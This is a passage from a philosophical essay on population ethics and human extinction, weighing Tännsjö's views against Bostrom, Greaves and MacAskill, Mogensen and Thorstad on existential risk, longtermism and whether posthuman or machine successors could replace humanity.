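In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, asks how many people could live if humanity settled other parts of the universe. He starts with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, which has roughly 10^13 stars. If each star could sustain 10^10 biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people, and we would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second we delay settling it.

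The loss is greater if people could exist as computer simulations. Bostrom assumes that a star could power 10^42 operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10^17. The supercluster could then run 10^38 minds at once, and each second of delay would mean about 10^29 fewer lives.

Bostrom concludes that a total utilitarian should put safety first, even though these figures seem to be a reason for the fastest possible technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything we do now is likely to change the date of settlement by only years or decades. Suppose the settled future would last T years. A delay of D years loses a fraction D/T of its value, and raising the probability of settlement by p gains a fraction p. The two balance when D = pT, so if T is a billion years, raising the probability by one percentage point makes up for a delay of 10 million years.

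Ten years later, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, applied similar arithmetic to very small reductions in existential risk, which covers both human extinction and the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. His most cautious estimate supposes that a billion people could live on earth for a billion years. At about a century per life, that makes 10^16 lives. Lowering the risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, is then worth 10^8 lives in expectation. The same reduction is worth far more on his larger estimates:

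| Future | Size | Expected gain from the same reduction |
|---|---|---|
| People on earth only | 10^16 lives | 10^8 lives |
| Biological humans across the accessible universe | 10^34 life-years, about 10^32 lives | 10^24 lives |
| Minds running on computers | 10^54 life-years, about 10^52 lives | 10^44 lives |

Bostrom adds that even if the last estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. His own inputs give 10^30, but the error does not affect his reasoning because it understates the result.

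Bostrom derives a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Besides extinction, the catastrophes to avoid include permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the greatest control over nature it could achieve, and futures in which advanced technology produces little of value.

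Tännsjö and Bostrom agree that we should count the happiness of people who may never exist, and that losing it would matter far more than any ordinary disaster. But Tännsjö prefers a long continuation, with people living poor but worthwhile lives on earth for millions of years, to a happy ending. That continuation would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition if it ruled out a much larger future, and Tännsjö's own theory gives him no reason to disagree. If Bostrom's larger estimates have even a modest chance of being right, a total utilitarian should care a lot about whether humanity leaves the earth, which Tännsjö mentions only in passing.

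### What follows if only existing people count

Bostrom's arguments are conditional on assumptions about value. In 2003 he set out what "standard utilitarians" ought to do. In 2013 he declined to settle which theory of value is correct and assumed, as a simplification, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one and that a life's value does not depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. He also offered reasons to reduce existential risk that do not depend on adding up lives. He cited Robert Adams's view that the future of humanity is a shared project to which we owe some loyalty, and he argued that if we do not yet know what is most valuable, we have reason to keep humanity in a position to find out.

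In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom also considered a utilitarian who cares about existing people and those who will exist anyway, but not about creating more. For this person, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. That would be a huge disaster, but on the same broad scale as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be "very important but not completely dominating". If some people alive today might survive long enough to benefit from settling space, speed matters as well as safety, because those who die waiting will miss the benefits.

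*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) works out this trade-off for superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence far more capable than humans. Bostrom supposes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence, if it went well, would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400. If launching it at once has a probability x of killing everyone, doing so still raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, when x is below about 97 per cent. If the technology would add only 20 years, the threshold falls to 33 per cent. When people can also wait for the technology to become safer, the best delay in most versions of his model is no more than a few years.

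How much delay a gain in safety justifies depends greatly on whether we count everyone who might exist or only people alive now. In the 2003 paper, which counts everyone, one percentage point of safety justifies a delay of 10 million years. In the simplest version of the 2026 model, which counts only people alive now, it justifies about five months when the initial risk is low. Each year of waiting reduces the average person's expected life by about 34 years, because some people die before the launch, while a percentage point of safety adds only 14 years.

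Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work, but he has not abandoned his earlier conclusion. Replying to a critic of the paper on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he would not endorse its evaluative standpoint all things considered, though it might form part of a more plausible view. Tännsjö would reject that standpoint because it leaves out the happiness of people who do not yet exist.

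### Strong longtermism

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend strong longtermism in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). They distinguish a claim about value from a claim about duty. The first is that in the most important decisions we face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The second is that we ought to choose such an option.

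The argument needs a large future that we can affect. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett 2023) reports Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of 10^18 to 10^45 expected future people, if space settlement or digital life has some chance of happening. In the 2021 version of their essay, Greaves and MacAskill also use 10^14 as a cautious figure for a future confined to Earth.

Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on the far future with malaria bednets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100. They suppose that a billion dollars of well-directed work on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. Each $100 would then lower it by one in a trillion, saving an expected 100 lives if there will be 10^14 future people and a trillion lives if there will be 10^24. With 10^14 future people, $100 spent against pandemics would save only about 0.02 lives, slightly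 fewer than bednets. The pandemic case therefore depends on a future population larger than this cautious estimate, and both cases depend on rough guesses about what the money would achieve.

Greaves and MacAskill say that their conclusion still holds if we reject the total view. They also consider a future population that will be large and about the same size whatever we do, as Southan (2022) explains in a summary of a paper by Andreas Mogensen. We might raise its average well-being by influencing which of several lasting conditions the world settles into. For instance, a world government or a set of powerful AI systems with bad values could keep a civilisation in a poor state for a very long time. Someone who sees no value in adding happy people can still think that preventing this would do enormous good.

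The argument assumes the same number of future people in both outcomes, but they would mostly be different people, because a change large enough to shape the world for centuries will affect who has children, and when. The argument therefore won't persuade anyone who thinks that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for some particular person. Tännsjö's objections to actualism help answer this view. If a woman should wait and have a happier child later, although the first child would have had no complaint, then we should also prefer happier future people to different, less happy ones.

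But this version of strong longtermism does not support Tännsjö's claim about extinction. It is about how to help people who will exist in any case, and if humanity dies out there will be no such people. Someone who rejects the total view can therefore care most about the far future and still give extinction no special priority.

### From value to duty

For a utilitarian, the claim about duty follows from the claim about value, because the right act is always the one with the best consequences. Greaves and MacAskill also want to persuade non-utilitarians. They argue that when one option is better by an enormous margin, our ordinary freedom to favour ourselves and the usual limits on what we may do for the greater good matter much less. In *The moral case for long-term thinking*, MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) add that we are morally required to work for the long term because the benefits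 are large and the personal sacrifices relatively small.

Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, thinks there are strong grounds for rejecting the principle that high stakes override these other considerations. He also argues that we may have no duty to bring about a better future, even one with much more value, because our choices change who will exist. Someone can consistently accept strong longtermism as a claim about value but reject it as a claim about duty.

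The appeal to small personal sacrifices would not help Tännsjö in any case, because he would ask the whole present generation to accept economic hardship and a period of despotism. He has to show that we must prevent extinction even when this requires very great sacrifices. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism. They reach no firm conclusion about whether a more expansive form, with much larger investments in the long term, is more plausible. Tännsjö's demands clearly belong to the expansive form.

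### Longer futures and better ones

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill comes closer to Tännsjö, arguing that it is good to create happy people, that civilisation should last as long and become as large as possible, and that our early extinction would be an enormous tragedy. Hyde (2023), in *The Problem with Longtermism*, quotes his remark that a civilisation "twice as long or twice as large" is twice as good, and calls this an applied version of the Repugnant Conclusion. That comparison goes too far, because the Repugnant Conclusion trades the quality of lives for their number, whereas MacAskill's remark concerns only length and size. A critical-level theorist could accept the remark for any civilisation whose members live well above the threshold, and MacAskill ends up close to a critical-level view with a low threshold in the same book.

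In 2025 MacAskill shifted the emphasis from making the future longer to making it better. His essay series *Better Futures* treats the expected value of the future as the chance that we survive multiplied by how good the future will be if we do. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 per cent, and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10 per cent of its potential value. The expected value of the future is then 8 per cent of the best possible value. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 per cent, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large.

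The percentages are illustrative, and a large problem may be hard to solve, so we cannot infer that money does more good when spent on improving the future. But the argument is consistent with Tännsjö's theory. If ordinary lives are worth +1 hedon, raising them to +2 would do as much good as doubling the number of people who ever live. Tännsjö concentrates on numbers and time because he believes that evolution keeps people only moderately happy. If later generations could change that, his theory would give them a strong reason to do so.

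### The 2021 statement

Greaves, MacAskill and Toby Ord signed the joint statement on the Repugnant Conclusion with Tännsjö. Bostrom did not, and Parfit had died in 2017. The signatories say that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, and that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the central goal of research in the field.

The statement leaves open which theory of population ethics is correct. A signatory could accept a critical-level theory, or doubt that we have any reason to create happy people. The statement removes a common reason for dismissing Tännsjö's premise, but it does not support the premise or address how bad extinction would be.

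MacAskill goes further in *What We Owe the Future*, where he calls the premises that lead to the Repugnant Conclusion "close to indisputable". Hyde objects that this is what makes the problem a paradox, since the premises seem true and the conclusion seems false. The objection is fair, because plausible premises alone do not settle whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise. But Hyde does not consider Tännsjö's argument that we have reason to trust the premises over our intuition against the conclusion, because that intuition is unreliable.

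## Where these views part and what would decide between them

Someone can accept the Repugnant Conclusion without sharing Tännsjö's view of extinction. A total utilitarian who expects future lives to be mostly miserable should welcome an early end to humanity. One who expects humanity to die out soon anyway would see little value in delaying extinction by a year, and one who expects happier beings to replace us may not mind our extinction at all.

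### Whether the future will be good

Pessimism is the view that lives typically contain more bad than good, so it would be better if they did not occur. Tännsjö traces it to Socrates, who said when facing death that even the king of Persia had never had a happier day than a night of dreamless sleep. Schopenhauer held that a frustrated desire is bad but a satisfied one has no positive value, so no life can be better than neutral. Many hedonists make the empirical claim that there is more pain than happiness.

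Epicurus answered that anyone who really believed this would kill himself. Tännsjö finds the answer too simple, because people may think suicide wrong, stay alive for the sake of others, or falsely believe that their lives will improve. He argues instead from evolution. Creatures that are happy on the whole want to go on living, which helps them survive. Unhappiness steers them away from danger, but he expects it to be the exception.

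A false belief that life is good would keep people going just as well as a true one. Tännsjö replies that the easiest way for evolution to produce the belief is to make it true, and that creatures generally do better with reliable beliefs. He adds that we can hardly be wrong about how happy we feel at a given moment, though we may misremember how happy we were over longer periods.

This reply makes large-scale self-deception less likely, but it does not show that happiness is what keeps creatures alive, since hunger and fear also make animals eat and flee. The argument is weakest for nonhuman animals, whose happiness also counts on Tännsjö's theory. Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many wild species produce far more offspring than they need to replace themselves, and that almost none of the offspring survive to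 reproduce. Some writers infer that suffering outweighs happiness in nature, though Mogensen considers their arguments far from conclusive.

The evidence about humans is also mixed. Mogensen cites an international survey in which 83.6 per cent of respondents called themselves very or quite happy, but notes that such reports may be exaggerated. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025) defends a tentative pessimism with figures on suffering, including 735 million malnourished people and 280 million with depression. But these figures cover only harms, so they cannot establish that harms outweigh benefits.

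The South African philosopher David Benatar does not rely on such evidence. He argues that it is always better never to exist, because the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Mogensen raises a problem for this argument. Benatar is indifferent between never existing and a life of mild pleasure without pain, say +1 in each of two periods. A life with +5 in one period and −1 in the other seems better than that life, so it cannot be worse than never existing.

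Tännsjö's more serious difficulty comes from his defence of the Repugnant Conclusion. To make the Z world seem less terrible, he suggested that ordinary lives might add up to about +1. But in the summary of his book in the Filosofisk tidskrift (2025) symposium, he predicts that most future people will live lives *well* worth living. Both claims can be true if life improves a great deal, but his evolutionary argument predicts only moderate happiness.

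A surplus of +1 is also very fragile. Suppose a life contains 500 hedons of happiness and 499 of unhappiness. It is not worth living if we have overestimated the happiness by half a per cent, or if unhappiness matters one per cent more than happiness. Tännsjö admits that his reply to the pessimists requires prioritarianism to be false. A life with 700 hedons of happiness and 300 of unhappiness is much less fragile, since unhappiness would have to matter more than twice as much as happiness to outweigh it.

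Tännsjö could give up the claim about ordinary lives, which the stepwise argument does not need. He would have to admit that life in Z is much worse than ours, and he would lose one of his ways of explaining away the intuition against Z, but his case for survival would be far stronger.

This matters for Bergström's objection that utilitarian rulers who expected a terrible future might exterminate humanity. Tännsjö insists that life is normally worth living, but the objection is about what the rulers should do if they believe otherwise.

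The rulers would not need to be confident that the future will go badly. Suppose it will contain the same number of people either way, and each life is worth +1 if the future goes well and −100 if it goes badly. Survival then has negative expected value if the chance of the bad future exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent. If good lives were worth +100, the chance would have to exceed 50 per cent. A utilitarian can answer that the rulers should wait, since extinction is irreversible and they may learn that things are better than they feared. That is a good reason to delay, but if the forecast remained bad, the theory would still require them to act.

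To settle the dispute with the pessimists, we would have to add up happiness and unhappiness over whole lives, on a scale with a meaningful zero. Asking people how they feel at random moments would reduce errors of memory, but we still would not know how many pleasant afternoons make up for a bereavement. In a 2015 paper on prioritarianism, Tännsjö insists that well-being must be an empirical notion, because otherwise our judgments of how well off someone is may already give misery extra weight. Even a perfect measurement would cover only people alive now, and most of the people in his argument would live in the distant future.

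### Whether extinction can be bad without a total view

Critical-level theories are one exception to Tännsjö's claim that nobody can reject the Repugnant Conclusion and still think extinction matters. Other philosophers have tried to explain why extinction is bad without adding up happy lives.

Many of them accept the *procreation asymmetry*, the view that adding a miserable life makes the world worse, but adding a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. Mogensen shows that this view does not imply that extinction would be better, even though some future lives will certainly be miserable and adding happy ones does not improve the world. In his example, Afryea lives alone at welfare level 5. Adding Beom-seok and Csaba at level 1 does not make the world worse, since both lives are worth living. Suppose instead that Beom-seok is at −1 and Csaba at 5. This seems better than having both at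 1, because Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. It therefore cannot be worse than Afryea living alone, although it contains a miserable life.

Similar reasoning makes it hard for a defender of the asymmetry to say that extinction is bad. Suppose Afryea rises from 5 to 6 and Beom-seok joins her at 1. It would be better if both were at 5, because welfare would be more equal and the total higher. But for the defender, a world with both at 5 is no better than one with Afryea alone at 5. The world at 6 and 1 therefore cannot be better than Afryea alone at 5, even though she has gained and nobody has lost. So the defender must reject benign addition, which Tännsjö and Huemer need for the first step from A to Z. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it lets the addition of happy people cancel out a real benefit. If there is some other reason to want humanity to survive, billions of additional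 happy lives might cancel that out too.

One such reason is that humanity has value of its own. Johann Frick compares it to great works of art and wonders of nature, which we should want to preserve for their own sake. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that we would wrong past people who made sacrifices for later generations if we let humanity end. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against all views of this kind. He compares extinction with an indefinite future in which every life is barely *not* worth living. He thinks extinction is better, and expects his opponents to agree. He then changes the lives one at a time until all of them are barely worth living, when survival is clearly better. If humanity has additional value, survival should become better than extinction while the lives still contain more bad than good overall. Fanciullo finds this implausible,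 and thinks his opponents can avoid it only by arbitrarily restricting when the additional value counts.

His opponents could accept the result. A novelist might reasonably choose to live through a year with slightly more pain than pleasure to finish a great book, and one might think the same about humanity. They would find it harder to explain *how* bad extinction would be. If we value humanity as we value a painting, it is not obvious that humanity lasting a million years would be a thousand times better than humanity lasting a thousand.

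Valuing achievement has a similar problem. Parfit expected the highest achievements in the arts and sciences to come in later centuries, but Mogensen suggests that we may care about the average level of achievement as well as its peaks. He thinks Francis Ford Coppola's directing career would arguably have been greater if he had stopped after *Apocalypse Now*. Someone who judges humanity's history in the same way might prefer it to end before a long decline, even a comfortable one.

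The theories give different verdicts on losing a long future, depending on how good the lives in it would have been:

| Theory | Lives at +50 | Lives at +1 | Lives at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Very bad | Bad, but one fiftieth as bad | Good |
| Critical level of +7 | Very bad | Good | Good |
| Procreation asymmetry | Neither good nor bad | Neither good nor bad | Good |
| Total happiness plus humanity's own value | Very bad | Bad | Depends on how much value humanity has |

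Tännsjö is wrong that only a total view can make extinction bad, but he is right that few rival views make the loss grow in proportion to the length of the future. The main question is whether it should. Owen Clifton, in an abstract published by Queen's University, objects that a dystopia may contain more net happiness than a utopia, yet losing the dystopia would not matter terribly. Tännsjö would have to say that it would, if the dystopia lasted long enough and its inhabitants were glad to be alive. Clifton's objection is therefore a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, and a reader who accepts Tännsjö's reasons for distrusting our intuitions about that case should also distrust the intuition behind Clifton's.

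### Whether a vast future makes reducing risk the priority

Tännsjö holds that whether an act is right depends on how its actual consequences compare with those its alternatives would have had. People deciding how to prevent extinction do not know these consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* distinguishes this kind of "objective" ought from subjective and prospective ones, which take account of the agent's limited knowledge.

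Tännsjö says little about how to choose without this knowledge. Experts disagree about how dangerous global heating is, and he thinks we should be cautious and give special weight to the more pessimistic assessments, as John Broome has urged, but he does not say how much. Expected value already gives a small chance of extinction a lot of weight because so much is at stake, so any extra weight would depart from the method that Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill use. Tännsjö's advice also applies to the danger that an attempt to set up a world despotism would trigger a nuclear war.

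Even on the ordinary method, a vast possible future does not guarantee that reducing risk today has enormous value. When Bostrom multiplies a small reduction in risk by 10^16 future lives, he assumes that if we avoid catastrophe now, we will probably keep avoiding it. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* examines what happens if we drop this assumption.

In his simplest model, each period of human existence has the same value v, and in each period there is the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

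v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20 per cent per century, the future is worth only four centuries, whereas at 0.1 per cent it is worth 999 centuries.

Now suppose we remove a fraction f of the risk in the present period and leave later risks unchanged. This raises our chance of surviving the period by fr. If we survive, the present period and everything after it are together worth v/r, so the gain is fr × v/r = fv. The risk cancels out because a higher risk gives us more to prevent now but also shortens the future we can expect if we survive. Halving the risk from 20 to 10 per cent is therefore worth exactly as much as halving it from 2 to 1 per cent, and removing it completely adds the value of only one period.

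Reducing the risk in every period is worth more, at f/(1 − f) × v/r. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, cutting it by a tenth in all centuries is worth five ninths of a century's value, and cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45 times a century's value. Thorstad also considers a future in which the value of each century grows linearly. Cutting the present century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth is then still worth only half the present century's value.

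Neither Thorstad nor Tännsjö applies the model to nuclear war, but it can be applied using Tännsjö's example of a 10 per cent chance of war each year. At that rate, the chance of war within ten years is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent. For simplicity, suppose that any such war would kill everyone. The last column of the table assumes, as before, ten billion people who live for 80 years at +1 hedon per life, so each year is worth 125 million hedons.

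| Yearly risk | Expected future | Total hedons |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every year | 9 years | 1.1 billion |
| None in the first year, then 10% | 10 years | 1.25 billion |
| 1% every year | 99 years | 12.4 billion |
| 0.1% every year | 999 years | 125 billion |
| 0.01% every year | 9,999 years | 1,250 billion |

One perfectly safe year adds one year to the expected future, while permanently cutting the annual risk of extinction to 0.01 per cent adds 9,990. The difference matters for the sacrifices Tännsjö would impose. Taking 100 hedons from each of ten billion people removes 1,000 billion hedons, and of the policies in the table, only the permanent cut to 0.01 per cent adds enough hedons to make up for that loss.

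The model also weakens the worry that a total utilitarian would keep demanding more from the present poor. With a 10 per cent risk every year, cutting the risk once by one in a million is worth only 1,250 hedons, compared with 125 billion if a billion years were otherwise assured. The demands become extreme again once the long-term risk is very low.

These results favour lasting institutions over temporary measures, which supports Tännsjö's case for a world state. He thinks that returning to sovereign states after the rescue would be suicidal, because the same dangers would reappear. But a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent adds up to about 1 per cent per century, and a world state would have to keep the risk of extinction from all causes that low for thousands of years. Bergström thinks it might become corrupt or collapse into civil war, as Yugoslavia did. Toby Ord, whom Tännsjö quotes, fears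 that a single world government could increase existential risk through global totalitarianism or by locking in bad values. The later struggle to make the world state democratic would also be dangerous.

The mathematician Olle Häggström pointed out to Tännsjö that his ten-year calculation assumes a constant risk. Tännsjö calls the remark correct but gloomy, since he expects the risk to rise as global heating makes life harder. If he is right, humanity can expect to survive fewer than nine more years without a remedy, and one safe year is worth even less than the table suggests.

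Many who give priority to existential risk instead expect that risk, though high now, will fall to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries. This is the "time of perils" hypothesis. Suppose the yearly risk stays at 10 per cent for ten years and then drops permanently to 0.01 per cent. The expected future is then about 3,490 years, and eliminating the first year's risk adds 388 years, compared with one year in the earlier example. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis is not well supported.

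But this version can matter even if we are not confident in it. If we give it a 1 per cent chance of being true, and a 99 per cent chance to the risk staying at 10 per cent, a safe year is worth almost five years in expectation. With Bostrom's larger populations, even a tiny chance could dominate the calculation. Whether we should let such small probabilities decide what we do is an open problem in ethics, and Tännsjö does not address it in his remarks on caution.

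### Whether the survivors must be human

Tännsjö imagines that he is the last human being and that a posthuman species will replace us. Its members are more intelligent and happier than we are, and they need fewer resources because they are smaller. His strong intuition is that it would then be all right for the human species to disappear with him.

The example separates his view from Frick's, because the successors provide more happiness but humanity is gone. Lavazza and Vilaça's *Human Extinction and AI* (2024) holds that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value because they are sentient, conscious and rational. Posthumans could have all these qualities, so anyone who wants to save *humans* in particular has to explain what else about us matters. Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’* argues that what we count as humanity's extinction depends on what we value about humans.

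Other animals may also outlive us. Mogensen notes that an engineered pandemic could kill every human while sparing distantly related species. Wild animal populations have shrunk under human pressure and might recover without us. If their lives are mostly good, a hedonist must subtract their additional happiness from the loss caused by our extinction, and the result might be a net gain. If their lives are mostly bad, our extinction would be worse than the loss of human happiness alone suggests. In the very long run, animals may need us, since only an advanced civilisation could protect life on earth from the brightening sun. Tännsjö's claim that extinction is the worst of evils is therefore most secure for a catastrophe that destroys all sentient life.

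Bostrom's largest estimates of the future consist almost entirely of minds running on computers. As Torres points out, Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", while Greaves and MacAskill include any descendants with at least our moral status, even if they are not biological. Under these definitions, a superintelligence that killed every member of our species might not cause human extinction, because it could count as human. Bostrom could still call the event an existential catastrophe if it permanently ruined the prospects for a good future.

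Torres distinguishes views on which extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves from views on which the loss of what would have followed is also bad. Torres mostly favours the first kind. If a superintelligence persuaded everyone to stop having children, without coercion or suffering, Torres would see nothing bad in the result. Tännsjö would count the loss of all later human happiness as bad, and only sufficiently happy successors could make up for it.

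Hedonistic utilitarianism also contains no separate rule against violent replacement. The victims' terror and lost happiness count against it, but enough happiness among the successors would outweigh them. In a review of Häggström's book *Here Be Dragons*, Bergström (2016) wrote that if conscious robots replaced us, they might avoid war and redesign themselves to feel far more happiness than we can. He wrote that this would be "bingo" from a hedonistic point of view, and that our disappearance might then be no more catastrophic than that of the Neanderthals.

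Tännsjö has said little about AI. In *Who Cares?* he mentions it as another existential risk and does not claim that global heating is worse. In his 2025 reply he lists artificial general intelligence alongside bioterrorism among the newer threats that make a world state necessary. He does not discuss in either work whether a machine could be happy, although on his theory this is the decisive question. Machines that felt nothing would add no hedons, however intelligent they were, and if they replaced all sentient life, the outcome would be as bad as an empty planet.

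Häggström thinks machines could be conscious. He says that if he discovered a good friend had a computer in place of a brain, he would probably still believe the friend had feelings. Bergström suspects he would conclude that the friend had been an artificial zombie all along. He adds that neither reaction proves much, and he is right, since the friend they both imagine behaves exactly as they would expect a person with feelings to behave.
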